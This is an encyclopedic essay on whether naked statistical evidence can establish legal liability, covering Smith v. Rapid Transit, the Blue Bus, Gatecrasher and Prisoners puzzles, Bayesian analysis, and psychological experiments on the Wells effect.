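# Naked statistical evidence: whether probabilities alone can establish legal liability

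## The puzzle: when a probability above the standard of proof is not enough

Naked statistical evidence is the frequency of a property in a group, offered as the only proof that a particular member of the group has that property. Suppose a bus injures someone in a town where one company runs most of the buses, and nobody can say whose bus it was. If the injured person sues that company, and its share of the town's buses is the only evidence against it, that evidence is naked. The base rate is the share of a group that has a given property, and the reference class is the group whose base rate someone applies to the individual.

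Common-law courts have mostly refused to hold people liable, or to convict them, on naked statistical evidence. Most philosophers who write about the subject think the courts are right, but they disagree about why. The refusal is puzzling because the statistics can make the case against the defendant more probable than the law appears to require. Legal scholars have debated this since about 1970, and philosophers since 1977, when L. Jonathan Cohen published *The Probable and the Provable*. The best-known example simplifies a lawsuit that predates the debate.

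### The bus on Main Street

Around one in the morning on 6 February 1941, Betty Smith was driving along Main Street in Winthrop, Massachusetts, when a bus came towards her at about forty miles an hour. She turned right to avoid it and hit a parked car. She remembered the bus as a "great big, long, wide affair" but had not seen whose it was. She sued the Rapid Transit company.

Her evidence about who owned the bus was all paperwork. The state's department of public utilities had licensed Rapid Transit to run three routes in Winthrop, one of them along Main Street, and the only other bus line in town did not use that street. The company's timetable had buses leaving Winthrop Highlands, which lay ahead of Smith as she drove, at 12:10, 12:45, 1:15 and 2:15, and the trip took thirty minutes. A bus that left at 12:45 would still have been on its way at one o'clock. The company conceded that a jury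 could decide whether the driver had been negligent if the bus belonged to the company and its employee was driving it on company business, so the remaining issue was whose bus it was.

The trial judge directed a verdict for the company, ruling that the evidence could not support a finding for the plaintiff, so the jury never considered the question. The state's highest court upheld the ruling. Justice Spalding (1945), in *Smith v. Rapid Transit Inc*, called the ownership of the bus "a matter of conjecture". The franchise did not keep private or chartered buses off Main Street, and Smith could very well have met one of those. Spalding conceded only that "perhaps the mathematical chances somewhat favor" her claim, and held that this was not enough.

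Spalding took the test for sufficient evidence from *Sargent v. Massachusetts Accident Co*, an insurance case decided a little over four years earlier. Upham Sargent, aged twenty-one and a good swimmer, set off alone in September 1934 to kayak down the Nottaway River in Canada, and nobody saw him again. One man found his paddle beside a whirlpool, and another found part of the kayak under some rocks the following spring. Sargent's parent claimed $5,000 on an accident policy, and the trial judge directed a verdict for the insurer. Writing for a majority of the court, Justice Lummus (1940) set that verdict aside, but first explained what a plaintiff must show. The claim has to appear more probable in the sense that "actual belief in its truth" exists in the mind of the tribunal, even if doubts linger. It is not enough that "mathematically the chances somewhat favor" the claim. The fact that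 most cars made this year are coloured and not black does not warrant a finding that some undescribed car of this year is coloured. Nor can a court conclude that one man died of something other than cancer just because most men do.

The plaintiff in *Sargent* won partly on general evidence about the river. A geologist testified that nobody could take a loaded kayak down the Nottaway without drowning, and the court knew of only three parties that had come down it safely. Lummus plainly did not object to reasoning from how such trips usually go to what happened to one man. But there was also a paddle, a piece of the boat, and a search by the Mounted Police, the Hudson's Bay Company and others that had turned up nothing. Smith had nothing comparable to the paddle. The court was still quoting the "actual belief" wording in 1956, in *Tucker v. Pearlstein*.

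The opinion in *Smith* does not contain the 80 per cent figure familiar from the philosophical literature, or any other percentage. Nobody had counted the chartered buses that used Main Street at night, so nobody knew how good the odds were, and the words "perhaps" and "somewhat" suggest that Spalding did not think them very good. One can therefore read the decision narrowly, as a ruling that Smith had not shown much of a probability. The passage borrowed from *Sargent* supports a broader reading, on which favourable odds alone would never be enough. Guerra-Pujol (2015), in *Visualizing Probabilistic Proof*, takes the broader reading and thinks it highly probable, given the franchise, that the bus was Rapid Transit's. He also finds the court's reasoning circular, since a witness who named the company could have been mistaken, and then too the bus "could very well have been" somebody else's.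 Risinger (2024), in *Off the Rails*, reconstructs the historical record of the suit at length from Smith's testimony and the other information available.

### Blue Bus, Gatecrasher and Prisoners

In 1971 the law professor Laurence Tribe put a number on the probability in a short hypothetical, which Guerra-Pujol reprints. A blue bus negligently runs the plaintiff down, and the plaintiff can prove that the defendant operates four-fifths of all the blue buses in town. Tribe asked what effect a court should give to that proof. He cited *Smith* as the real case behind "this famous chestnut", a phrase that Guerra-Pujol takes to suggest that law teachers had been using the example for some time. The Blue Bus hypothetical fixes the odds at four to one, so nobody can answer, as on the narrow reading of *Smith*, that the probability was too vague or too close to even.

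Later writers changed the details. In a version by Charles Nesson, another law professor, the road is dark, the driver sees only that the vehicle is a bus, and the Blue Bus Company runs 80 per cent of the buses on that road. Other versions make the victim colour-blind and refer to all the buses in town, or set the share at 75 per cent. The reference class in these similar-looking cases changes from blue buses in town to buses on one road to all buses in town, and a company might have quite different shares of the three.

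Cohen's example is the Gatecrasher. A thousand people are in the stands at a rodeo, and both sides accept that only 499 of them paid. The organisers issued no tickets, and no witness can say whether a spectator called A paid or climbed over the fence. The probability that A did not pay is .501. If a civil plaintiff needs only a probability above one half, the organisers can recover the admission money from A. Cohen thought it "manifestly unjust" that A should lose when there was a .499 probability that he had paid. Unlike in Blue Bus, the argument against A works equally well against everyone else in the stands, so the organisers could sue all thousand spectators and win every time, even though everyone would know that 499 of the verdicts were wrong.

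Nesson's Prisoners shows that the puzzle also arises at probabilities far above the Gatecrasher's .501, in criminal law, where the standard of proof is much higher. In the version given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Legal Concept of Evidence*, twenty-five prisoners are exercising in a yard when twenty-four of them attack and kill a guard. The other prisoner refuses to take part, but nobody can tell which one he was. The state picks one prisoner at random and prosecutes him for murder, with no other evidence. The probability that he is guilty is 24/25, or .96. If proof beyond a reasonable doubt means a probability of .95, the evidence meets the standard, yet there is wide agreement that the court must acquit. Many later authors use a hundred prisoners and ninety-nine killers, which raises the probability to .99 but does not seem to make anyone more willing to convict.

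In *Reasonable Doubt and Permissive Inferences*, Nesson (1979) used the prison yard example to examine jury instructions that American prosecutors relied on. These instructions let a jury infer, say, that a man found at an illegal still was operating it, or that a man who possessed heroin knew it was imported. Nesson held that reasonable doubt is inconsistent with an "unassisted leap from aggregate likelihood" to guilt in a specific case. Nesson worried about the effect of such leaps on public respect for verdicts, so the complaint was about trials as institutions at least as much as about knowledge.

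Blue Bus involves one accident and one culprit, and the doubt is about which company was responsible. Gatecrasher and Prisoners involve many wrongdoers, and the doubt is about whether the defendant is one of them. Schauer (2021), in *Statistical Evidence and the Problem of Specification*, argues that this difference removes the puzzle from Gatecrasher and Prisoners altogether. A court starts from a specified act and asks whether the defendant committed it, rather than whether he has done something illegal. There were 501 separate fraudulent entries at the rodeo, and the chance that A made any particular one of them is one in a thousand. Likewise, if the charge is that a prisoner stabbed the guard in the chest, and there was one such wound, a prisoner drawn at random from a hundred has a one in a hundred chance of having inflicted it. On Schauer's account, Blue Bus remains a puzzle because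 the wrong is definite and only the culprit's identity is in doubt.

This seems right about burglary, which is Schauer's own comparison. A man who admits to one of ten recent burglaries, without saying which, is hard to convict of any. It is less convincing about the rodeo, which A entered only once. The organisers want the price of A's own seat, so the relevant act is A's entry, whenever it took place, and the probability that nobody paid for that entry is .501, not .001. A prosecutor in the prison case could try something similar by charging participation in a joint killing and leaving open who struck which blow. The Gatecrasher and Prisoners are therefore probably still usable examples, although the bus case avoids this complication.

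### What a standard of proof might be

A standard of proof sets how strongly a fact must be established before a court may find it. Civil courts in the United States ordinarily require a preponderance of the evidence, and those in England require proof on the balance of probabilities. Criminal courts require proof beyond a reasonable doubt. American law also has an intermediate standard, "clear and convincing evidence", for special kinds of case. A natural reading of the civil standard is a probability above one half. Courts have avoided putting a number on the criminal standard, but scholars usually assume .9 or .95 for the sake of argument.

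There is a well-known argument for reading the standards this way, which goes back to a 1968 article by the legal scholar John Kaplan. It treats a verdict as a decision under uncertainty. Let *p* be the probability, on all the evidence, that the defendant is liable or guilty. Let C1 be the cost of a wrongful finding against the defendant, and C2 the cost of wrongly refusing to make one. A finding is mistaken with probability 1 − *p*, so its expected cost is (1 − *p*)C1. A refusal is mistaken with probability *p*, so its expected cost is *p*C2. The court does better to find against the defendant when

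(1 − *p*)C1 < *p*C2.

Adding *p*C1 to both sides gives C1 < *p*(C1 + C2), and therefore

*p* > C1 / (C1 + C2).

In a civil case, taking money from a defendant who does not owe it is about as bad as denying money to a plaintiff who should have it. If C1 equals C2, the threshold is .5. Criminal lawyers often repeat the maxim that it is better for ten guilty people to go free than for one innocent person to suffer. If that means a wrongful conviction is ten times as bad as a wrongful acquittal, the threshold is 10/11, or about .91. The .95 in Nesson's example corresponds to a ratio of nineteen to one.

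One criticism of the formula is that it includes only the harm done by mistakes, although a correct conviction presumably has some value too. This is easily fixed by letting C1 stand for the whole difference in value between acquitting an innocent person and convicting him, and C2 for the whole difference between convicting a guilty person and acquitting him. The formula keeps the same form. A harder problem is that the formula implies the threshold should vary with the stakes, so that murder would require more proof than shoplifting, but the law sets one standard for all crimes. Some writers draw on Ronald Dworkin to argue that a varying standard would also be unfair, because accused people have a right to have the state give the same weight in every case to the harm of convicting the innocent. A threshold of .91 also does not guarantee ten wrongful acquittals for each wrongful conviction,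 because the actual ratio depends on how strong the evidence is in the cases that come to court.

None of this helps much with Blue Bus. If the company's share of accidents matches its share of buses, a court that always finds against Blue Bus will be wrong in about twenty of every hundred such accidents, compared with about eighty for a court that never does. A probability of .8 falls below the threshold only if the judge regards a wrongful award of damages as more than four times as bad as a wrongful refusal. Hardly anyone thinks that about ordinary accident claims, and a judge who did would have to apply the same ratio to every other plaintiff.

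### Bayes' theorem and the witness

Legal probabilism is the view that probability theory is the right tool for analysing evidence and standards of proof at trial. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Probabilism* (2021), it has grown since the second half of the twentieth century, along with the economic analysis of law, but remains a minority position among legal scholars. Its defenders mostly use "probability" to mean a degree of belief that the evidence justifies. They need some such meaning because the bus either belonged to Rapid Transit or did not, and talking about the chance of a past event would otherwise seem confused.

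The basic tool is Bayes' theorem, a rule for revising a probability when new evidence comes in. In terms of odds it reads:

posterior odds = likelihood ratio × prior odds.

The prior odds are the probability that a hypothesis is true divided by the probability that it is false, before the new evidence is considered. The likelihood ratio is how much more probable the evidence is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. Suppose a defendant's blood matches blood from the scene of a crime. A match is certain if he left the blood and has a 5 per cent chance of occurring by coincidence if he did not, so the likelihood ratio is 1 divided by .05, or 20. If the probability that he was the source was 1 per cent before the test, the prior odds were 1 to 99. Multiplying them by 20 gives odds of 20 to 99 after the test, a probability of about .17. Jurors who hear "5 per cent" and conclude that he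 is 95 per cent likely to be the source are making a common mistake called the prosecutor's fallacy. They confuse the probability of a match if he is not the source with the probability that he is not the source if there is a match.

We can also use the theorem to describe an eyewitness whose testimony would give the same probability. Suppose the Blue and Red companies run the same number of buses, so the prior odds are even. A witness who identifies colours correctly four times in five, whichever colour the bus is, reports a blue bus. The likelihood ratio is .8 divided by .2, or 4, so the posterior odds are 4 to 1 and the probability that Blue Bus is liable is .8. In Tribe's case there is no witness, but the company's share of the buses already makes the odds 4 to 1. The two plaintiffs' claims are equally probable, yet nearly everyone expects the plaintiff with the witness to get to a jury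 and the other to lose, as Smith did. Psychologists have also found in experiments that people are reluctant to impose liability on statistics alone.

### Hearing the evidence and resting a verdict on it

Courts do consider statistics. Admissibility, which is whether a court may hear an item of evidence, is separate from sufficiency, which is whether all the evidence in the case meets the standard of proof. Evidence must be relevant to be admissible, but this requirement is easy to meet. The American federal rules ask only that an item of evidence change the probability of some fact in the case, in either direction and by any amount. On a common interpretation, from the legal scholar Richard Lempert, evidence is relevant when its likelihood ratio is not 1. If the culprit, the defendant and half of all possible suspects have type A blood, the ratio is only 2 to 1, but the match is still relevant.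 A judge may exclude relevant evidence for other reasons, for instance because it would confuse or prejudice the jury.

Smith's problem was the sufficiency of the evidence, not its admissibility. The franchise and the timetable were before the court, and Spalding's opinion rests on what they could prove. The three hypotheticals also concern sufficiency. One can accept that a jury may properly hear that Blue Bus runs 80 per cent of the buses, alongside evidence such as a smear of paint or a driver's logbook, and still deny that the 80 per cent figure is enough for a verdict by itself.

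### Four claims that do not fit together

With these pieces in place the puzzle can take a stricter form. Each of the following has a good deal going for it:

1. A court should find against a defendant whenever the probability of liability or guilt, on all the evidence, exceeds the threshold for that kind of case.
2. In Blue Bus, the Gatecrasher and Prisoners, the statistics put the probability above the threshold.
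3. A verdict against the defendant in those cases would be wrong.
4. If an eyewitness's testimony produced the same probability, a verdict against the defendant would be acceptable.

The first three cannot all be true. The fourth rules out the obvious solution, which is to raise the standard of proof. Raising the civil threshold to .85 would change the result in Blue Bus, but the plaintiff with the witness would then lose as well. So the problem with the fleet statistics does not seem to be that the probability they yield is too low.

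The fourth claim may be weaker than it looks. Real jurors are not told that a witness is right exactly four times in five. They see a person who seems confident or shifty, and they form an impression without putting a number on it. If a judge did tell them that the only witness was wrong 20 per cent of the time, some of them might hesitate to find liability on that evidence too. Guerra-Pujol instead treats the parallel between testimony and statistics as a reason to be less reluctant to rely on statistics, since all evidence leaves some chance of error and the only difference with testimony is that the number is hidden.

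Philosophers and lawyers disagree about which claim to give up. Some probabilists reject the second. They argue that a plaintiff who offers only a market share has left out evidence one would expect to see, so the real probability is lower than the share suggests. A few reject the third and would let the plaintiff win. A larger group rejects the first and holds that a standard of proof requires something other than a high probability, such as knowledge or a justified belief in the defendant's liability. The Massachusetts court in effect took this view in 1940, when Lummus required actual belief. But Lummus did not explain why a juror who learns that the defendant owns four in five buses should not believe, on that basis, that this bus was the defendant's.

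## What experiments show about the reluctance

People other than judges also hesitate over favourable odds. In 1992 the psychologist Gary Wells published experiments in which people read a version of the bus case, estimated the probability that the bus company was responsible, and gave a verdict. Different versions produced nearly the same estimates but very different verdicts. Psychologists call this gap between stated probability and verdict the Wells effect. It contradicted their usual model, in which a juror estimates a probability and finds against the defendant if the estimate exceeds a threshold. Under that model, evidence that leads to the same estimate should lead to the same verdict.

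### Mrs Prob's dog

In Wells's story, a bus swerves on a county road and kills the dog Mrs Prob is walking. She is colour-blind and cannot say what colour the bus was. Only the Blue Bus Company and the Grey Bus Company use the road, and she sues Blue Bus.

Tripp (2010), in *The Effects of Low versus High Cognitive Load on Judgments of Probability*, reprints two versions of the evidence. In the tyre-track version, an investigator takes a print of the tracks on the dog and compares it with every bus in the two ten-bus fleets. The print matches 80 per cent of the blue buses and 20 per cent of the grey ones, so eight of the ten matching buses are blue and the probability that a blue bus killed the dog is .8. In the weigh-attendant version, a man at a weigh station ten minutes' drive from the accident wrote "blue bus" in his logbook ten minutes before it happened. Records show that his entries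 are right 80 per cent of the time for either colour, which also gives .8 if the two companies send equally many buses down the road. In a third version, the investigator uses a matching technique that is 80 per cent accurate, finds that the tracks match a blue bus, and tells the court he believes a blue bus killed the dog.

*평결 판단에서 웰스효과의 확인과 평결 오류 위험성 지각의 영향*, by 석 and 김 (Seok and Kim, 2013), two psychologists in South Korea, shows the size of the gap between probability estimates and verdicts among Wells's participants. After reading about the tracks, participants put the probability at about 70 per cent on average, with most answering around 80 and some answering 50, but only 10 to 20 per cent found Blue Bus liable. When the investigator added that he believed it was a blue bus, the estimates stayed the same, but 60 to 70 per cent found the company liable.

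From these figures we can roughly estimate how many people contradicted the threshold model outright. If everyone answered either 80 or 50, an average of 70 means that two thirds answered 80. Even if every liability verdict came from those people, about half of all participants thought Blue Bus 80 per cent likely to be responsible and still would not make it pay. Wells tested judges as well as laypeople. Friedman and Turri report in *Is Probabilistic Evidence a Source of Knowledge?* that both groups were typically unwilling to impose liability on such evidence, so legal training does not seem to remove the reluctance.

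The tyre tracks are a trace of the accident itself, so they are not quite naked statistical evidence. But they only narrow the search to ten buses, and the plaintiff must then rely solely on the share of those ten that are blue. The reluctance evidently extends to such mixed evidence.

Later researchers have replicated the effect, though often with small samples. 석 and 김 replaced the dog with a laptop, because Koreans and Americans might feel differently about dogs, and gave the story to 46 students. They excluded 17 who failed a question about the civil standard of proof. Of the remaining 29, six of the 15 who read only about the tracks found the company liable, compared with 11 of the 14 who also read the investigator's opinion. If one more of the 15 had found the company liable, the difference would not have been statistically significant by the usual cut-off. The table compares these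 results with earlier ones, including those from *Jurors' Use of Naked Statistical Evidence* (Niedermeier, Kerr and Messé, 1999), which added a version in which a computer program identifies the bus.

| Study | Evidence against Blue Bus | Average stated probability | Share finding liability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wells | Tracks only | 60–70% | 10–20% |
| Wells | Tracks and investigator's belief | 60–70% | 60–70% |
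| Niedermeier and colleagues | Tracks only | 73% | 30% |
| Niedermeier and colleagues | Tracks and investigator's belief | 75% | 60% |
| Niedermeier and colleagues | Tracks and computer's conclusion | 78% | 54% |
| 석 and 김 | Tracks only | 75% | 40% |
| 석 and 김 | Tracks and investigator's belief | 74% | 79% |

Tripp compared the tracks with the weigh attendant, and also varied how strong the evidence was and how hard it was to remember a sequence of colours. Overall, 44 per cent of participants found liability on the attendant's entry and 24 per cent on the tracks. Both figures include people who had read that the evidence pointed to Blue Bus with a probability of only 40 per cent. Among those given the 80 per cent versions, the average probability estimate was higher for the tracks (77 per cent) than for the attendant (69 per cent). Tripp expected the gap in verdicts to close when participants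 had seven colours to remember and so had little attention to spare. It did not clearly close in the 80 per cent versions, where 73 per cent of participants with seven colours found liability on the attendant's entry and 46 per cent on the tracks. With two colours, the figures were 46 and 29 per cent. Each group had about a dozen members, so these comparisons support only tentative conclusions.

With the easier memory task, more than half of the participants refused to find liability on the attendant's word, although in the story he was right four times in five. This fits the suspicion that people also hesitate to rely on a witness when the testimony comes with a stated error rate. The claim that people would accept an equally probable eyewitness case holds for many participants in these experiments, but far from all.

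### Explanations of the gap

Wells's own explanation was that evidence influences a verdict only if the juror's belief about the disputed fact affects what the juror must believe about the evidence. Suppose a grey bus killed the dog. The tracks still matched eight blue buses and two grey ones, so a juror can decide for Blue Bus while accepting everything the investigator said. If the investigator had instead testified that a blue bus did it, he would have been wrong, and a juror who decided for Blue Bus would have to disbelieve him. Wells called this fact-to-evidence reasoning. It is close to the philosophical condition of sensitivity, which a belief meets if the person would not have held it had it been false.

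Niedermeier and colleagues tested this against simpler ideas. One was that people like to share a conclusion with another human being. The computer version counts against that, since the program's conclusion persuaded almost as many people as the investigator's, and the difference was not significant. Another idea was that any definite conclusion will do, regardless of its source. The first experiment supported this, with 57 per cent finding liability in the two versions with a conclusion, compared with 30 per cent without one. But Tripp reports that in the second experiment, whether a witness stated a conclusion made no significant difference.

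That second experiment tested whether people refuse to find liability when they can easily imagine that the defendant is innocent. In a "full match" version, the tracks perfectly matched eight blue buses and two grey ones. In a "partial match" version, they were an 80 per cent match for one blue bus and a 20 per cent match for one grey bus. The researchers expected participants to imagine a grey culprit more easily in the full-match version, where two grey buses fit the tracks exactly. They did, and 25 per cent of them found Blue Bus liable, compared with 47 per cent in the partial-match version.

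This result counts against Wells's explanation. The report of a partial match, like that of a full match, stays true whichever bus killed the dog, so by his account it should have been no more persuasive. The result supports the imagination hypothesis better than any other the team tested, but their measures of how easily people imagined a grey bus accounted for only part of the difference in verdicts. The design also has a problem, because a tyre print's degree of resemblance to a bus is not itself a probability. A print that resembles one bus by 80 per cent and another by 20 per cent does not obviously make the first bus four times as likely to be the culprit, and some participants may have treated the partial match as a much better identification.

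Also in 1999, D. L. Sykes and J. T. Johnson proposed instead that people find a defendant liable when they would be surprised to learn that the less probable story was true. According to Tripp, surprise helped explain verdicts when a witness testified that a blue bus had killed the dog, but not when people had only the probabilities.

Hal Arkes and two colleagues then replicated the Wells effect in five experiments, published in 2012. They proposed a looser model of how jurors decide, in which anything that changes the estimated probability also changes the verdict, but some things change the verdict without changing the estimate. Tripp's data are consistent with the first part of this model. Averaged over both kinds of evidence, 47 per cent of participants found liability when the evidence made it 80 per cent probable, compared with 20 per cent when the evidence made it 40 per cent probable.

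Zamir, Ritov and Teichman (2014) offer a wider explanation in *Seeing is Believing*, arguing that people dislike basing liability on any inference, statistical or not. Earlier studies had found that people were reluctant to rely on circumstantial evidence, which proves a fact only through inference, even when it was more reliable than direct evidence such as an eyewitness account. This reluctance persisted in four experiments by Zamir and colleagues that controlled for the usual explanations: that people give circumstantial evidence a lower probability, that much of it is statistical, and that direct evidence makes it easier to rule out rival stories. They call it an anti-inference bias and say it supplements the older explanations without necessarily refuting them. The bias also conflicts with what courts ask of fact-finders. *New Evidence About Circumstantial Evidence*, which describes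 seven further experiments on the bias, notes that courts commonly instruct fact-finders to weigh circumstantial evidence without prejudice.

If Zamir and colleagues are right, the reluctance to rely on naked statistical evidence is one case of a more general aversion to inference, and theories that look for a special defect in statistics are misdirected. But the dog experiments don't fit a simple version of this idea. Participants fairly readily accepted the conclusion that a blue bus was responsible when an investigator or a computer had inferred it from the tracks. Perhaps people dislike drawing the inference themselves, which would be closer to the idea that they want somebody else to commit to a conclusion.

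### The cost of being wrong

In their second experiment, 석 and 김 gave seventy students the tyre-track evidence alone, varied only a closing paragraph, and dropped ten who failed the question about the standard of proof. Half of the remaining sixty had read that the laptop was cheap, so a mistaken verdict would do little harm to the company's finances or its reputation for safe driving. The other half had read that it was an expensive new model and that a mistake would do serious harm to both. The average probability estimates, 68 and 73 per cent, did not differ significantly, but 90 per cent of the low-harm group found the company liable, against 57 per cent of the high-harm group.

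The decision-theoretic account of the standard of proof would predict part of this, since damage to the company's reputation makes a wrongful finding worse and so raises the threshold. A juror who puts the probability at .7 should refuse once a wrongful finding seems more than about 2.3 times as bad as a wrongful refusal. So at least some people who call the defendant's liability probable but refuse to impose it may be applying a higher threshold than their instructions set.

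The costs cannot explain Wells's original comparison, though, because the company stood to lose the same amount whether the plaintiff had only the tracks or also the investigator's opinion. The 90 per cent figure also needs some caution because, as 석 and 김 point out, an experimenter explained the civil standard aloud this time, after so many students had failed the question in the first experiment, and this may have pushed people towards liability. Even so, nine in ten students were willing to hold a company liable on evidence that had persuaded four in ten in the earlier experiment, so the reluctance seems to depend a good deal on circumstances.

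### Lottery tickets and zebras

People make a similar distinction when there is no trial and nobody to blame. Friedman and Turri asked 138 Americans to read about a woman whose belief turns out to be true. In one story she says that a stranger's lottery ticket is a loser, and 11 per cent of readers said she knew this. In another she says that a striped animal in a zoo is a zebra and not a painted mule, and 78 per cent said she knew. When the animal was in a farmer's field instead, 73 per cent did. Doubts about whether her belief was justified do not explain the difference. Of the 47 people who read the lottery story, 38 said both that her belief was justified and that there was some chance of error, and the gap between the stories remained among only the people who gave both answers.

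They suggest that people distrust conclusions about an individual when the evidence concerns the population it comes from. They kept the probability fixed and varied whether the evidence concerned the individual or the population. In one story, a man wonders whether his spider plant contains a certain chemical, and either a test on the plant or a book about spider plants gives a 99 per cent likelihood. With the test, 68 per cent of participants said that he knew, compared with 49 per cent with the book. A story about fibres in a beret gave 61 and 42 per cent, and a third, about an ancient bowl, showed no significant difference. A similar experiment about soil gave 48 and 27 per cent, but the printed story places the man's land in Springville while the general information concerns soil in Springfield. If participants saw that wording, some of them had a good reason to say the man didn't know.

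These results make the lottery look like an extreme case. About half the readers were willing to say that someone knew a fact about one plant, beret or bowl on the basis that it was true of 99 per cent of the group. Philosophers often use lottery examples to argue that statistics cannot give knowledge, but laypeople's views about lotteries have been disputed. *Lottery judgments* (Ebert, Smith and Durbach, 2018) used two surveys to examine seven hypotheses about those views, comparing statistical evidence with testimony and with mixtures of the two.

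If jurors want to know that a defendant is liable before they find against him, judgments like these could produce the Wells effect. But this link is a guess, because Friedman and Turri did not ask for verdicts and the bus experiments described here included no questions about knowledge.

### Bias or good judgment?

Researchers have read the same findings in opposite ways. Tripp calls the effect a "grave error in judgment" and hopes that courts can train jurors out of it. The philosopher Lewis Ross writes that psychologists have "empirically vindicated" philosophers' judgments about these cases, but the experiments vindicate those judgments only by showing that many other people share them. Krauss, in *Against the Alleged Insufficiency of Statistical Evidence*, accepts that the intuition is powerful but argues that courts should still let statistics suffice.

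Calling the refusals mistakes assumes that a juror ought to find liability whenever the probability exceeds one half, which is the claim in dispute. The instructions given to participants do not quite settle whether the refusals are mistakes either. Tripp told participants to rule for a side if more than 50 per cent of "the evidence" favoured it, and 석 and 김 used a similar definition. But a share of the evidence is not the same as the probability of a claim, and someone might reasonably wonder how to apply that rule to a plaintiff who has brought hardly any evidence.

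It is also unclear whether participants who write down 80 per cent believe it. The story gives them the number, and they can repeat it without thinking. They might still wonder why nobody checked the matching buses for damage or asked which of them were on the road that morning. Their real estimate could then be lower than the stated one, and the gap between probability and verdict would be smaller than it appears.

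## Whether the probability is really as high as it looks

Some legal probabilists keep probability as the measure of proof but argue that the company's liability is less probable than the statistics make it seem. They think a juror who writes down 80 per cent while wondering why nobody inspected the buses may be reasoning well.

### Missing evidence

In an early version of this argument, the legal scholar David Kaye wrote in 1979 that the fact-finder may draw an inference from evidence the plaintiff has not brought, such as damage to a bus or a driver's recollections. Richard Posner, a federal judge and a founder of the economic analysis of law, attributed the discomfort to a tacit assumption that the fleet statistic is the only evidence the plaintiff can obtain. Sullivan (2019) cites both replies in *A Likelihood Story*, along with Posner's suggestion that courts may do well to make such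 plaintiffs investigate harder.

Kaye's inference is an ordinary use of Bayes' theorem, and invented numbers show how strong it has to be to defeat the plaintiff. The odds start at 4 to 1 that the bus belonged to Blue Bus. Suppose that if it did, a reasonable search would turn up more evidence against the company 70 per cent of the time, so the plaintiff would have nothing more to present 30 per cent of the time. If the bus belonged to someone else, she would find nothing more against Blue Bus 95 per cent of the time. The likelihood ratio for her lack of further evidence is .3 divided by .95, or about .32. That cuts the odds to 1.26 to 1, a probability of .56, and she still wins. If a search would succeed 80 per cent of the time, the probability falls to .46 and she loses. With these numbers, the inference defeats her only if further evidence was quite easy to find.

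Dale Nance, another evidence scholar, objects to thin evidence for a different reason. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he holds that a verdict against a defendant needs reasonably complete evidence, meaning what a conscientious investigation would produce. This requirement concerns the weight of the evidence and doesn't change the probability, so a plaintiff who never asked for the timetable would lose even if .8 were exactly the right figure on the evidence she did bring. Other probabilists include completeness in the calculation. Kaye and Richard Friedman would lower the probability of liability when the evidence is incomplete or one-sided, and Lazic (2026), in *Relative Plausibility Versus Probabilism*, discounts the likelihood ratio. Dahlman and Nordgaard weigh the costs and benefits of seeking more evidence. They think a court should ask how likely it is that more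 investigation would switch the decision from conviction to acquittal, and whether that chance justifies the cost of investigating.

These arguments fit Blue Bus, where the plaintiff may well be to blame for how little evidence she has. They fit Prisoners much less well, because in that case there is no other evidence to find. *Merely Statistical Evidence and the Principle of Indifference*, an undated draft, describes a version in which the riot is on film, but the prisoners wear identical jumpsuits and the picture is too grainy to show a face. The prosecutor would then have nothing further to offer whether the defendant was guilty or innocent, so his failure to offer more has a likelihood ratio of 1 and the probability stays at .96. People still do not want to convict, even though a conscientious investigator has already done everything possible, which satisfies Nance, and no further inquiry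 could change the decision, which satisfies Dahlman and Nordgaard.

*Reconciling Bayesian Epistemology and Narration-based Approaches to Judiciary Fact-finding* (2017) raises the same difficulty about the rodeo. Kaye's reply may well describe how a court would handle a real gatecrasher, but the puzzle returns if we stipulate an "abstract gatecrasher" about whom no more evidence will ever turn up.

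One reply is that readers do not really accept such stipulations. Steele and Colyvan (2023), in *Meta-uncertainty and the proof paradoxes*, suspect that people told to consider only the fleet statistic still think about timetables, and that people told about the prison yard still think about cameras. That could explain much of the reluctance, but it would not help a judge decide a case in which the cameras really were useless.

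### From the fleet to the bus

Even if no evidence is missing, we still need a way to get from the proportion of buses that are blue to the probability that a blue bus hit the plaintiff. The usual way is to apply the principle of indifference, which assigns equal probabilities to possibilities when the evidence favours none of them over the others. If a hundred buses use the road, eighty of them are blue, and one of the hundred hit the plaintiff, then each bus has a probability of .01 of being the one, and the probability that it was blue is .8.

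*Merely Statistical Evidence and the Principle of Indifference* gives an example in which the principle is badly misapplied. Somebody has scribbled all over a library book, and the only suspects are Annie, who carries 80 pens, and Bob, who carries 20. Treating every pen as equally likely to have been used gives a probability of .8 that Annie did it, which is absurd. Either Annie or Bob decided to scribble and then reached for a pen, so the probability should be split evenly between the two people. The draft takes this correction from the philosopher Michael Huemer, who would apply indifference to whatever comes first in the order of explanation. By the same reasoning, if the collision was a murder arranged by the head of one of the two companies, the probability that Blue Bus did it is .5, however many buses it has.

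The draft then supposes that exactly one of the two companies has a reckless policy, which gives each of its buses a 5 per cent chance of crashing, and that exactly one bus crashed. Before the crash, either company is equally likely to be the reckless one. If it is Blue Bus, the probability of exactly one crash among its 80 buses is

80 × .05 × .95⁷⁹ ≈ .070.

For the rival's 20 buses it is

20 × .05 × .95¹⁹ ≈ .377.

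The probability that Blue Bus was responsible is therefore .070 / (.070 + .377), or about .16. It is this low because a reckless fleet of eighty would probably have had more than one crash. If the policy makes each bus only 1 per cent likely to crash, the same calculation gives just under .7.

How much this matters depends on what causes bus accidents. The draft argues that they usually begin with company conduct, since employers answer for their drivers' mistakes on the theory that they could have hired or trained better. That seems doubtful, because courts generally make an employer pay for a driver's carelessness at work without proof that the employer did anything wrong. If most collisions come from momentary lapses at the wheel, more miles mean more lapses, and .8 is about right if the two companies' buses are driven equally far and equally well. But the plaintiff in Blue Bus has offered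 no evidence for these assumptions.

Prisoners needs no such assumption, because the prosecutor picks the defendant at random, which gives every man in the yard the same chance of being prosecuted. The draft accepts that the probability really is .96 and that Prisoners remains a puzzle.

### Which group?

An individual belongs to many groups, and those groups usually have different base rates. This is the reference class problem, which the logician John Venn described in 1866. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia, 3 per cent of smokers and 0.1 per cent of people who exercise regularly have lung cancer. Neither figure gives the risk for a smoker who exercises regularly.

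Mark Colyvan, Helen Regan and Scott Ferson applied the reference class problem to statistical proof in 2001. Their main example was Charles Shonubi, a heroin smuggler whom prosecutors had compared with other couriers caught at the same airport. He was also a toll collector on the George Washington Bridge, and the statistics for toll collectors would have been very different. The same problem arises in the rodeo case. A belongs to the crowd in the stands, but he also belongs to the class of people with a history of trespassing or the class without one. If another class would have given a different probability, the .501 seems to depend on which class somebody chose.

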